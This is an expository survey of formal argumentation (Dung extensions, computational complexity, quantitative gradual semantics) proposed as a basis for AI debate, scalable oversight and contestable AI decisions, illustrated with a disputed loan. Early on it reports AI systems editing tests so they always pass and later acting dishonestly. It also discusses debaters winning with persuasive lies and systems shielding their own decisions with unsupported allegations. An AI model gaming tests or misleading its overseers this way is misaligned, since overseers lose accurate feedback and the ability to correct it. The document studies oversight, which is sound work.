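# Formal argumentation frameworks as a foundation for adversarial oversight of AI

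## Overseeing AI through objections and replies

Formal argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence research that represents a dispute as a network of arguments and uses the network to compute which arguments can be accepted. Adversarial oversight means supervising an AI system by having another party, human or machine, look for objections to its output. Both involve objections and replies, so the mathematics of formal argumentation might give adversarial oversight a more rigorous foundation.

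Adversarial oversight addresses a problem that grows as AI systems improve, which is that the person in charge of a system may be unable to tell whether its output is any good. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent carrying out a quantitative social science project. The instructions are open-ended, the work involves many decisions with several plausible options each, and some requirements are unstated. For instance, the agent should not calculate statistics for hundreds of subgroups and then pick the most surprising one to analyse. Even an expert would find the finished project very hard to judge. Poor supervision can also do harm. Li and colleagues note that in slightly misconfigured programming environments, AI systems often cheat by editing the tests so that they always pass, and some have gone on to act dishonestly in settings unrelated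 to code.

Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, define it as the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback during training when human judges have limited skill and time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) points out that existing methods for aligning AI with human intentions rely on that feedback. Asking the system to justify its answer may not help, since people may be no better at judging the justification than the answer.

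*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) shows how objections might help by comparing tasks that are increasingly hard for a human to oversee. A human can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture. A human cannot demonstrate a backflip by an oddly shaped robot, but can still judge one. For harder tasks, the human cannot judge the result either, because it contains a flaw too subtle to notice. One could then train a system to point out flaws as well as give answers. But an alleged flaw may itself be hard to assess, and the allegation may have flaws of its own that someone would have to point out. Repeating this process leads to a debate, in which one side makes arguments and the other points out flaws in them until the human knows enough to decide.

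The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* presents debate between AI systems, with a human moderator, as the main line of work under that name. In Irving and colleagues' version, two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one side can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday, and Alice answers Alaska while Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them sees no further statement that could change the judge's mind. The judge hears only the single line of objections that the debaters chose to pursue, not every consideration for and against the two places.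 The scheme depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question for each setting. Seven years later Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, sketched an argument for an AI system's safety that relies on debate, but they did not think anyone could yet make that argument a strong one.

With contestability, the objection usually comes from a person affected by a decision. A decision is contestable if someone can challenge it on stated grounds and have it revised when the challenge succeeds. Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, observe that law and policy already call for this. The European Union's data protection regulation safeguards the right "to contest the decision" in automated decision-making, and OECD principles call for information that lets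 people challenge an outcome that harms them. On their account, a contestable system has to explain itself, respond to the grounds of an objection and correct any fault the objection exposes. Explainable AI typically does only the first of these. AI debate mainly shapes a system during training, and the system can later answer questions without debating them. People contest a decision after it has been made, in order to change it.

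### A disputed loan

Leofante and colleagues illustrate contestation with a bank that uses three rules to decide on loans. An applicant with a job and no career breaks counts as continuously employed, continuously employed applicants get a loan, and all others are refused. Someone whose career break was parental leave could object that the rules are biased against people who take it. The dispute is more instructive if the two sides also disagree about the evidence.

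Suppose a bank's AI system refuses an applicant a loan on the grounds that her employment was not continuous. She answers that she was on parental leave, which does not count as a break. A second system, which reviews complaints for the bank, replies that the leave is undocumented. She then sends a letter from her employer confirming it.

| Argument | Content | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Refuse the loan, employment was not continuous. | |
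| *b* | The break was parental leave, which does not count. | *a* |
| *c* | Nothing documents the leave. | *b* |
| *d* | The employer's letter documents it. | *c* |

In this field, an argument is a claim together with the reasons for it. *Toward Artificial Argumentation* (Atkinson, Baroni and colleagues, 2017), a review of the field, describes one way to write an argument as a pair (Φ, α), where Φ is a set of logical formulas, the premises, and α is a claim that follows from them. In argument *a*, the claim is that the bank should refuse the loan. The premises are that her employment was not continuous and that the bank refuses loans in such cases, though the bank's system states only the first explicitly.

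One argument *attacks* another when the two are incompatible. Their claims may contradict each other, or the claim of one may contradict a premise of the other, which is how *b* attacks *a*. An attack alone doesn't refute an argument. The arrow from *c* to *b* shows that the two conflict, but whether *b* can still be accepted depends on what other arguments people make.

*Support* is the relation in which one argument backs another. If the bank's handbook listed parental leave among the absences that do not interrupt employment, an argument citing the handbook would support *b*. Atkinson and colleagues warn that the word covers several rather different things, depending on the kind of backing.

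An *argument graph* is the set of arguments with arrows for the attacks and, in some versions, for the supports. The loan graph is a chain in which *d* attacks *c*, *c* attacks *b* and *b* attacks *a*. Real disputes branch and loop, as in a medical example from Atkinson and colleagues. One argument recommends diuretics for a patient with high blood pressure, and another recommends beta-blockers. The two attack each other because giving one treatment rules out the other. A third argument attacks the argument for beta-blockers because the patient has emphysema.

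A *judge* is the human or model that reads a debate and decides its outcome. Formal argumentation replaces the judge's opinion with a mathematical rule that takes a graph as input and returns the arguments that one can accept together. Everyone who applies the rule to the same graph gets the same answer. In the loan example, the refusal stands while *a* is the only argument. Then *b* defeats *a*, *c* defeats *b* and restores *a*, and *d* defeats *c*, which restores *b* and defeats *a* again. This establishes only that the bank's stated reason for refusing fails, not that the applicant is entitled to the money, because none of the four arguments has "grant the loan" as its claim.

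### Two separate literatures

Formal argumentation came out of attempts to capture everyday reasoning in logic. In classical logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added, but new information can overturn an everyday conclusion. A bank clerk might see that an applicant's contract began ten years ago and is still in force, conclude that the applicant has worked without a break, and then withdraw that conclusion on hearing of a year away. Logicians call this kind of reasoning nonmonotonic. It also appears in logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer derives answers from them. Under a convention called negation as failure, the program treats a statement as false when it cannot derive it. Argument *c* works in much the same way, because it draws a conclusion about the leave from the absence of a document, and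 a single new document overturns it.

By the early 1990s there were several formal systems for such reasoning. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, gave a common account of them. The paper starts from the saying that whoever has the last word laughs best, and from a mock quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. One says that negotiation is impossible because the other's government does not recognise hers. The other answers that her government does not recognise his either. She replies that his is a terrorist government, which would justify the refusal to recognise it. If the quarrel stops there, she has had the last word. Dung formalises this using only a set of arguments and a record of which attacks which, ignoring their content. Many of the major approaches to nonmonotonic reasoning, and logic programming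 as well, are special cases of this framework.

An argument that the framework accepts may still be false. A retrospective that reused Dung's title 25 years later, *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, compares acceptance to a supreme court decision, which a person may accept without believing it. In the loan dispute, *d* is accepted because nobody has attacked it, and the calculation does not check whether the employer's letter is genuine.

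AI debate developed separately from formal argumentation. In proposing it, Irving and colleagues drew on complexity theory and on programs that learn games such as Go by playing against themselves, but cited no work on formal argumentation. Six years later, Leofante and colleagues wrote about machines that exchange objections with people and with other machines, and did not cite the debate proposal.

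In an early theoretical paper on AI debate, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) considered the literature on argumentation frameworks but largely set it aside as less relevant to their purpose, though they liked formal argumentation researcher Henry Prakken's work on rules for dialogue. One of their reasons was that the frameworks deal with nonmonotonic reasoning, in which people can retract claims. This is not a convincing reason to keep the fields apart, because the judge of a debate reasons in the same way. In the holiday example, the judge may lean towards Bali, then back to Alaska when the passport problem comes up, then to Bali again. Their other reason is more fundamental. Formal argumentation takes the language of a debate and the structure of its arguments as given, while Kovařík and Carey wanted to know how the arguments relate to the world.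 Dung's definition does leave this out, since it applies only once someone has supplied the arguments and the attacks.

For a long time, specialists had to write out knowledge bases by hand, and the labour kept argumentation methods out of most practical use. Language models have changed this. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which a language model turns ordinary text into arguments and attacks, and a separate program works out which arguments to accept. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026), a paper on debate among language models, also discusses Dung's frameworks as background.

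### Three questions

Whether formal argumentation can strengthen oversight turns on three questions, and a good answer to one of them is no evidence about the others.

**Does the verdict follow correctly from the graph?** In the loan example, anyone can check by hand that *b* and *d* are accepted and *a* and *c* are rejected. A graph with hundreds of arguments and loops of mutual attack needs a program. Vasileiou and colleagues want the language model only to propose arguments and relations, and a solver that follows fixed rules to compute the verdict. If a language model also gave the verdict, it might fail to account for *d* and uphold the refusal even though every argument and relation in the graph was correct.

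**Does the graph match the reasoning it represents?** When a computer builds arguments from a knowledge base, it can find the attacks among them mechanically. Atkinson and colleagues say that finding attacks in ordinary text is as challenging as finding the arguments themselves. The remark that nothing documents the leave could be an attack on *b*, or it could be a polite request for paperwork, in which case there is no arrow from *c* to *b*. The mismatch could also be worse. Suppose the bank's system refused the loan because of the applicant's postcode and produced the sentence about continuous employment afterwards. The graph would accurately show the stated reasons, but the applicant could defeat *a* without affecting what caused the refusal. Leofante and colleagues ask that explanations be faithful, meaning that they reflect the model's true reasoning, because an unfaithful explanation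 leads people to object to the wrong thing.

**Does the adversarial process bring out the arguments that matter?** If the applicant does not know that she may send a letter, *d* never enters the graph. Argument *c* then goes unanswered, so a correct rule applied to an accurate record of what everyone said upholds the refusal. The bank may miss something too. Argument *b* combines a statement of fact, that the break was parental leave, with a statement of policy, that such leave does not count, and *c* challenges only the fact. If the bank's terms did count leave of more than a year, nobody would have raised the decisive objection. AI debate tries to prevent such gaps by rewarding each side for finding what the other would prefer to leave out. But each side is rewarded for winning over the judge, and Kovařík and Carey point out that misleading arguments may let a compelling lie beat the correct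 answer on a question such as which of two immigration policies is better for society.

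## Which arguments survive attack

The saying about the last word works when each argument attacks only the one before it, as in the loan dispute. It can't settle a dispute in which two arguments attack each other, because neither comes last. Dung replaced the saying with definitions that cover both cases.

An *argumentation framework* is a pair (*A*, *R*), where *A* is a set of arguments and *R* is a set of ordered pairs (*x*, *y*), each meaning that *x* attacks *y*. For the loan dispute, *A* = {*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*} and *R* = {(*b*, *a*), (*c*, *b*), (*d*, *c*)}.

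A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks itself or another member. In the loan graph, {*a*, *c*} is conflict-free but a poor set to accept, because *d* attacks *c* and neither *a* nor *c* attacks *d*. A set *defends* an argument if each of the argument's attackers is attacked by at least one member of the set. So {*d*} defends *b*, whose only attacker is *c*. Every set defends an argument that has no attackers, such as *d*. A set is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. The admissible sets in the loan graph are the empty set ∅, {*d*} and {*b*, *d*}.

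The *characteristic function* Γ takes a set *S* and returns all the arguments that *S* defends. Enlarging *S* never shrinks Γ(*S*), because the larger set still contains whatever did the defending. Dung used these notions to define four kinds of extension:

- A *complete extension* is a conflict-free set *S* with Γ(*S*) = *S*. It defends all its members and leaves out nothing that it defends.
- The *grounded extension* is the smallest complete extension. Every graph has exactly one, though it may be empty.
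- A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. Every graph has at least one.
- A *stable extension* is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. Some graphs have none.

Dung compared a complete extension to the beliefs of a confident agent who accepts everything he can defend. *On the Complexity of the Grounded Semantics for Infinite Argumentation Frameworks* (2025) describes the grounded extension as what a maximally sceptical reasoner should accept.

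For a finite graph, one can compute the grounded extension by starting from the empty set and applying Γ until nothing changes. In the loan dispute, only *d* has no attackers, so Γ(∅) = {*d*}. *d* defends *b* by attacking *c*, so Γ({*d*}) = {*b*, *d*}. Applying Γ again adds nothing. The set would have to attack *b* to admit *a*, and only *c* attacks *b*. The grounded extension is therefore {*b*, *d*}, and the bank's stated reason for refusing does not survive.

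Labels can express the same result. An argument is *in* if it belongs to the extension, *out* if a member of the extension attacks it, and *undecided* if neither holds. Here *b* and *d* are in, while *a* and *c* are out. No argument is undecided, and none could be in a finite graph without cycles. Dung proved that such a graph has exactly one complete extension, which is also grounded, preferred and stable, so the choice among the four definitions matters only when attacks form a cycle.

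### One disputed letter

Suppose the bank's reviewing system now adds argument *e*, that the letter is forged, and the applicant answers with *f*, that the letter is genuine. Arguments *e* and *f* attack each other because they are contradictory. Argument *e* also attacks *d*, because a forged letter is not valid documentation.

Every argument in the enlarged graph has an attacker, so Γ(∅) is empty, the iteration stops immediately, and the grounded extension is ∅. There are two preferred extensions, {*b*, *d*, *f*} and {*a*, *c*, *e*}. In the first, *f* defeats *e*, which restores *d*, and *d* defeats *c*, which restores *b*. In the second, *e* defeats both *f* and *d*, which restores *c* and then *a*. Both extensions are also stable.

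| Argument | Under the grounded extension ∅ | Under {*b*, *d*, *f*} | Under {*a*, *c*, *e*} |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: refuse the loan | undecided | out | in |
| *b*: the break was parental leave | undecided | in | out |
| *c*: nothing documents the leave | undecided | out | in |
| *d*: the letter documents it | undecided | in | out |
| *e*: the letter is forged | undecided | out | in |
| *f*: the letter is genuine | undecided | in | out |

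The new disagreement concerns only one letter, but it leaves the whole case undecided. That result is fair, since whether the refusal stands now depends on the letter. An investigator can follow the arrows back from *a* to the loop between *e* and *f*, where one good argument would settle the case. If the employer confirms by phone that it wrote the letter, a new argument *g* attacks *e* and nothing attacks *g*. The iteration then yields {*g*}, {*d*, *f*, *g*} and finally {*b*, *d*, *f*, *g*}, so the refusal is defeated again.

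When a graph has several extensions, there are two common ways to decide whether to accept an argument. A reasoner accepts it *credulously* if at least one extension contains it, and *sceptically* if every extension does. Under preferred semantics, the disputed letter makes all six arguments credulously acceptable and none of them sceptically acceptable. Credulous acceptance is hard to use on its own because it permits both *a* and *b*, even though *b* attacks *a*.

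Fichte, Hecher and colleagues (2026) make the same point with a medical example in *Diversity of Extensions in Abstract Argumentation*. Doctors under time pressure can start treatment X, start treatment Y or wait for more data. The graph has three stable extensions, one for each option, so a credulous reasoner may accept any of them but learns nothing about how they compare. Fichte and colleagues measure the distance between two extensions by counting the arguments that belong to exactly one of them. The extensions for X and Y have no arguments in common and differ by six, while the extension for waiting shares some arguments with each and differs from each by four. The two extensions in the letter dispute are also six apart, the maximum possible with six arguments. However, splitting one argument into two increases the distance without deepening the disagreement.

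Sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics can accept arguments that the grounded extension leaves out. Suppose one record says the applicant took a break for parental leave and another says it was for sick leave. The two records attack each other, and both attack the bank's claim that she simply left her job. That claim attacks the argument that the break should not count against her. There are two preferred extensions, one for each record, and both include the argument that the break should not count. The grounded extension is empty, because the iteration cannot start until someone settles which record is right. This result could be too cautious, since she is excused either way, or it could be sensible, since two records that contradict each other give little reason to trust either. The graph doesn't contain the information needed to choose between these readings.

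### Odd cycles

The dispute between *e* and *f* is a cycle of two arguments with two consistent resolutions, but a cycle of odd length has none. Suppose three witnesses each testify that the next one is lying, with the third accusing the first. Accepting the first witness rules out the second, which clears the third, which rules out the first. The only preferred extension is the empty set, and there is no stable extension. An argument that attacks itself is the shortest odd cycle.

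Dung argued that a knowledge base can lack a stable outcome because of the situation it describes, whereas many logic programmers at the time thought it must contain a bug. One of his examples is a matchmaking problem in which the first person prefers the second, the second prefers the third and the third prefers the first. No pairing lasts, because one partner always prefers the third person, who is unpaired and willing to accept. Another example comes from cooperative game theory, where Dung showed that a solution in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense is a stable extension of a suitable graph. They believed that every cooperative game had such a solution, but about twenty years later Lucas constructed a ten-person game without one, and such games turned out to model meaningful economic systems. Preferred extensions always exist, so they still give a partial answer in these cases. If a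 finite graph has no odd cycles, every preferred extension is stable, so a stable extension always exists.

Odd cycles can cause practical problems under stable semantics because they can leave a graph with no stable extension. Every argument then belongs, vacuously, to all stable extensions. Gaggl, Linsbichler and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Results of the Second International Competition on Computational Models*, follow the usual convention of counting every argument as sceptically accepted in this case. For example, the original loan graph would have no stable extension if it also contained one irrelevant sentence that contradicts itself and attacks nothing else. A program that tests for sceptical acceptance under stable semantics would then accept both the refusal and the argument that defeats it, although the grounded extension would still be {*b*, *d*}.

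The grounded extension is also vulnerable to a self-defeating argument if that argument attacks another one. For example, a note claiming that no document in the file is reliable, including the note itself, attacks both itself and *d*. Since no other argument attacks the note, nothing can defend *d*, and *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* all become undecided. Preferred semantics gives the same result. A system that lets outsiders add arguments would do well to screen out self-defeating ones before computing which arguments survive.

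### How hard the verdict is to compute

The grounded extension is easy to compute. Each application of Γ either adds an argument or ends the calculation, so the number of steps is at most a polynomial in the size of the graph. The other semantics require a search through sets of arguments. Gaggl and colleagues list the standard results for finite graphs:

| Semantics | Is the argument in some extension? | Is the argument in every extension? |
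|---|---|---|
| Grounded | P-complete | P-complete |
| Preferred | NP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Stable | NP-complete | coNP-complete |

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes, and coNP is the class for which it can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is no. A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in it. No polynomial-time method is known for any NP-complete problem. Whether one exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

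Fichte and colleagues use a translation that shows why credulous acceptance is hard to decide. It turns a logical formula into an argument graph. The formula joins several clauses by "and", and each clause is a list of alternatives such as "*x* or not *y*". Each variable becomes two arguments, *x* and not-*x*, which attack each other and any clauses they make true. Each clause becomes an argument that attacks a final argument φ, which stands for the whole formula. An admissible set that contains φ has to attack every clause, so for each clause, it must include an argument that makes that clause true, and it cannot include both *x* and not-*x*. Such a set exists exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. A fast method for credulous acceptance would therefore give a fast method for satisfiability, the best-known NP-complete problem.

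Sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics requires an argument to be in every preferred extension. Deciding it is harder still, because it nests one search inside another. To show that an argument fails, one must find a preferred extension that omits it, and checking that a candidate is preferred requires ruling out any larger admissible set that contains it.

*Counting Complexity for Reasoning in Abstract Argumentation* (2018) gave lower bounds on the time needed for credulous acceptance in graphs that are close to being trees. The bounds assumed the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that the satisfiability problem 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts, so these bounds have lost their support. The entries in the table still hold because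 they don't depend on the hypothesis. The discovery doesn't speed anything up in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input small enough to fit in a computer's memory.

Worst cases are a poor guide to typical graphs. The best evidence on typical graphs comes from the International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation (ICCMA), which began in 2015. Wallner announced the final results of the sixth edition in February 2026 (*ICCMA 2025*, 2026). The organisers used 322 graphs, each with at least 100 arguments, and gave the programs 1,200 seconds per question (Apostolakis, Popescu and Wallner, *Sixth International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation*). A program's score was its average time in seconds, counting each unfinished question as 2,400, so lower was better.

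In the main track, mu-toksia and Fudge each won four of the ten tasks, and Scallop won two. On credulous acceptance under complete semantics, which gives the same answers as under preferred semantics, mu-toksia narrowly beat Fudge, scoring 88.2 to 89.4 (lower is better). Mu-toksia also won on sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics, the hardest problem in the table above, with 127.2. Given the penalty, that score means it failed on at most about 5 per cent of the graphs. The organisers dropped grounded semantics from the competition in 2021, presumably because it had become too easy.

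For oversight, a verdict that others can check matters more than speed. When a main-track program answered that an argument was credulously acceptable, it had to output a set of arguments as a *witness*. Checking a witness for the complete-semantics task takes little work: the set must be conflict-free, contain the argument and counter every attack. A "no" to a credulous question has no such short witness, because it means that no suitable set exists. For these answers, the organisers had a separate logic program produce a proof, which they then checked. The checks caught some erroneous outputs from one program, ASSAT-amsat, in two tasks. In a track for graphs that change over time, mu-toksia and Scallop disagreed on one question.

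An argument graph about a single loan would be far smaller than these. If a system reaches the wrong verdict on such a graph, the likely cause is a missing argument or a misplaced arrow.

### Choosing a semantics as an oversight policy

A designer who picks a semantics also decides what happens when the arguments don't settle a case. Atkinson and colleagues describe attitudes to deciding what to believe or do that range from extremely sceptical to extremely credulous. In the dispute over the letter, a cautious policy uses the grounded extension, which leaves the refusal undecided, so the file goes to a human. A permissive policy accepts any position that can defend itself. The bank could then keep its refusal by pointing to {*a*, *c*, *e*}, and the applicant could demand its withdrawal by pointing to {*b*, *d*, *f*}. Both would be following the policy, so whoever chooses the extension decides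 the case.

The permissive policy suits tasks where any reasonable answer will do. For example, an assistant planning a holiday can act on one defensible plan even if another exists. The policy is poorly suited to supervising a system with an interest in the outcome, because an unsupported allegation of forgery would be enough to protect the system's decision.

The cautious policy has drawbacks too. It takes up human time, and anyone who can add a pair of conflicting arguments can force a referral. It also doesn't settle what happens while the case awaits review. If the refusal stays in force until someone reads the file, "undecided" means "refused" for the applicant, and the allegation still has its intended effect. The bank needs a separate rule about who bears the delay, because no semantics supplies one.

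*Rashomon Memory* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) describes a prototype that applies the cautious policy to the memory of an AI agent that helps a team deal with a client. Three components, all run by the same language model, keep separate records of the same events, one focused on the relationship, one on risk and one on finance. A 15 per cent discount, for example, went into the risk record as a pricing precedent and into the finance record as lost margin. When the team asks a question, each component proposes an answer and may attack the other proposals as misleading for that question. A program then computes the grounded extension of the resulting graph.

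Sadowski and Chudziak tried four questions. When the team asked about its current risk exposure, the risk component attacked both of the others, finance attacked relationship, and nothing attacked risk. The grounded extension contained only the risk proposal, so the system gave that answer, with its reasons for setting the other two aside. When the team asked how to prepare for the client's quarterly review, each component attacked both of the others. Every proposal was attacked, so the grounded extension was empty. The system presented all three recommendations with their objections to one another and a note that the choice depended on the team's current priority. A permissive system could have picked any of the three, since each one alone is a preferred extension.

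On the other two questions, the system combined several proposals. For one question, no component attacked another. For the other, the risk and finance components both attacked the relationship component, which left two survivors.

This is evidence that the design can be built, but Sadowski and Chudziak say they make no claim about how well it works. They did not compare it with simpler methods or run a user study. They add that with only three proposals, simple rules of thumb would often have reached the same results. The formal step is also only as good as the attacks that the language model generates, and nothing in the architecture prevents the model from generating them indiscriminately.

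Their rule for choosing a response also has a gap, because it depends only on which proposals are in the grounded extension. Suppose relationship and finance attack each other, and risk neither attacks them nor is attacked by them. The grounded extension then contains only risk, so the system would present risk as the winner, though nothing has defeated the other two. Checking the labels would avoid this, because relationship and finance are labelled undecided here, whereas they were labelled out in the question about exposure. An overseer who wants to see every unresolved conflict should ask for the undecided arguments even when the extension isn't empty.

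Other designs avoid undecided cases by breaking ties in advance, for example with numerical strengths. In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) let only the more credible of two conflicting pieces of evidence attack the other. The graph then has no cycles, and every piece of evidence is either in or out. But if the credibility scores are wrong, the result doesn't show that there was a close dispute a person might have wanted to see.

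### Acceptance and truth

An accepted argument may still be false, since acceptance depends only on the graph, and a true one can be rejected because nobody has answered the attack on it. This is the obvious objection to using these frameworks for oversight. Dung also acknowledged that no one can formally prove that the theory behind the acceptance rules is correct, and that the only way to argue for it is with convincing examples.

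A defender of the approach can accept all this and reply that overseers need verdicts that new arguments can overturn, and that a verdict is contestable because it depends on the graph. An overseer who doesn't know the truth can at least see which arguments the verdict rests on, add an objection and get a new verdict by the same rule. A bare statement that the loan should be refused, with 90 per cent confidence, doesn't allow this.

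The reply is good but incomplete, because a rule that is open to true objections is equally open to false ones. Suppose the bank's system adds *e* and the applicant never hears of it, so *f* is missing. Nothing attacks *e*, and the iteration gives {*e*}, {*c*, *e*} and {*a*, *c*, *e*}. The refusal then stands on an allegation for which nobody gave evidence. If she hears of it and adds *f*, the case is undecided, and she still needs the employer's phone call to win. Revisable verdicts protect people only if they learn of the arguments against them and have the means and time to answer.

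The reply is also weaker for AI debate, which mainly uses verdicts to train a system. A bank can reopen a loan case when the employer calls back. But if a developer has already rewarded a model based on a mistaken verdict, a later argument corrects the graph, while the model stays the same until someone retrains it.

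## Giving arguments numerical strengths

Dung's framework gives every attack the same force. In the dispute over the letter, even a far-fetched, unsupported allegation of forgery is enough to leave the whole case undecided. An overseer may want to record how strong each argument is, and to let several modest points add up.

A *quantitative bipolar argumentation framework* (QBAF) allows both. It has four parts, (*A*, *R*⁻, *R*⁺, τ): a set of arguments, an attack relation, a support relation, and a function τ that gives each argument a *base score* between 0 and 1. No argument can both attack and support the same argument. The base score is an argument's strength before accounting for its attackers and supporters. A *gradual semantics* is a rule that computes each argument's final strength σ, where 0 means total rejection and 1 means total acceptance.

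Some versions also give each arrow an *edge weight* between 0 and 1. In *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025) multiply the strength of an attacker or supporter by the weight of its arrow before counting it. They read the base score as prior belief in an argument and the edge weight as the argument's relevance to the one it attacks or supports. An employer's letter that is certainly genuine but says little about why the applicant was away would have a high base score and a low edge weight.

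### Two formulas

*Modular Semantics and Characteristics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs* (Mossakowski and Neuhaus, 2018) splits gradual semantics into two steps. An *aggregation* step combines the strengths of an argument's attackers and supporters into one number, *g*. An *influence* step then moves the base score up if *g* is positive and down if it is negative. Two common semantics that fit this pattern are DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate) and quadratic energy.

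| Step | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | *g* = ∏(1 − attacker's strength) − ∏(1 − supporter's strength) | *g* = Σ(supporters' strengths) − Σ(attackers' strengths) |
| Influence function | *h*(*x*) = *x* | *h*(*x*) = *x*² / (1 + *x*²) |

The symbol ∏ means multiplying over all the attackers or all the supporters, and Σ means adding. A product over no arguments equals 1. Both semantics then compute the final strength in the same way:

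- If *g* ≥ 0, σ = τ + (1 − τ) · *h*(*g*).
- If *g* < 0, σ = τ − τ · *h*(−*g*).

So *h* is how far an argument's strength moves from its base score towards 1 or 0, as a fraction of the full distance. In a graph without cycles, one starts with the arguments that have no attackers or supporters, whose strengths equal their base scores, and works towards the argument in question. The time this takes grows linearly with the size of the graph.

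*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its system with the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works. A language model produced one supporting argument, scored at 0.85, and one attacking argument, scored at 0.70. Suppose the claim starts at 0.5. In DF-QuAD, *g* = (1 − 0.70) − (1 − 0.85) = 0.15, so σ = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575. In quadratic energy, *g* = 0.85 − 0.70 is also 0.15, but squaring makes small imbalances count for very little, so *h*(0.15) is only about 0.022 and σ is about 0.511. Both results are above 0.5, the paper's threshold for calling a claim true. The paper's figure shows a final strength of 0.75, which DF-QuAD would give only if the claim had started at about 0.71.

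In other cases the two formulas lead to opposite verdicts. Suppose a bank gives a base score of 0.5 to the claim that an applicant will repay. Three arguments support the claim, each with a strength of 0.4: her landlord's reference, her regular rent transfers, and a letting agency's clean record. One argument, that she missed several card payments last year, attacks it with a strength of 0.8.

| | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
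|---|---|---|
| Aggregate *g* | 0.2 − 0.6³ = −0.016 | 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 |
| *h* | 0.016 | 0.138 |
| Final strength | 0.492 | 0.569 |
| Verdict at a threshold of 0.5 | reject | accept |

DF-QuAD treats the three supporters as slightly weaker together than the one attacker, because each extra supporter closes only part of the remaining gap between their combined strength and 1. Quadratic energy adds up their strengths. The applicant's loan therefore depends on which formula the bank uses, even though nobody disputes the arguments, the scores or the arrows.

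The formulas also give different results for the original loan dispute, in which *d* attacks *c*, *c* attacks *b* and *b* attacks the refusal, *a*. If every base score is 1, DF-QuAD gives *d* and *b* a strength of 1 and *c* and *a* a strength of 0, which matches the grounded extension. Quadratic energy gives strengths of 1 for *d*, 0.5 for *c*, 0.8 for *b* and about 0.61 for *a*. Under this formula, a single attacker at full strength only halves its target's strength, so the refusal stays above the threshold even though nobody has answered the employer's letter.

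*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a web version of Freedman and colleagues' system in which the user picks DF-QuAD, quadratic energy or a third formula in the settings. This choice is useful for research, but in a bank, someone should fix the formula before any case comes in. Otherwise, whoever controls the settings can try all three and keep the result they prefer.

### Principles for comparing formulas

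Researchers compare gradual semantics by listing properties that a sensible one should have. Yin and colleagues use three that matter here:

- *Balance*: if the attackers and supporters of an argument have the same strengths, they cancel out and the argument keeps its base score.
- *Neutrality*: attackers and supporters with a strength of 0 make no difference.
- *Monotonicity*: adding or strengthening an attacker never raises the target's strength, and adding or strengthening a supporter never lowers it.

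DF-QuAD and quadratic energy satisfy all three principles, so these can't decide between them in the case of the missed card payments. Quadratic energy also satisfies a stricter form of monotonicity, which requires every additional attacker of non-zero strength to make some difference, but DF-QuAD fails it. The difference between the two forms probably explains why Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, list DF-QuAD as violating monotonicity while Yin and colleagues list it as satisfying it.

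The failure comes from saturation. Potyka (2018) points out in *A Tutorial for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation with Continuous Dynamical Systems* that once one attacker has a strength of 1, the product over attackers is 0 and the other attackers have no effect. The same happens with supporters. Alfano and colleagues take an argument with a base score of 1 and one attacker of strength 1. DF-QuAD gives this argument a strength of 0. Adding a second attacker and one supporter, both of strength 1, raises the argument's strength back to 1.

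Saturation is a serious weakness in a system that people are supposed to be able to challenge. If an argument has even one supporter of strength 1, the product over supporters is 0, so *g* cannot be negative and no number of attackers can push the argument below its base score. A model that scores one of its own supporting arguments at 100 per cent makes its conclusion immune to direct attack until an objector weakens that supporter. Capping base scores at, say, 0.95 would soften the effect.

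Potyka designed quadratic energy to avoid saturation, but it uses only the difference between the attackers' total strength and the supporters' total strength, so two attackers with no supporters have the same effect as 1,002 attackers with 1,000 supporters. If the argument has a base score of 1 and every attacker and supporter also has a strength of 1, the argument ends at 0.2 in both cases. Alfano and colleagues find this unsatisfactory and propose formulas that also take into account how large the two totals are. With seven attackers and five supporters, one of their formulas gives 0.9, while quadratic energy still gives 0.2. It isn't obvious that 0.9 is a better answer for an argument with seven unanswered attackers, and both formulas satisfy all twelve principles that Alfano and colleagues check.

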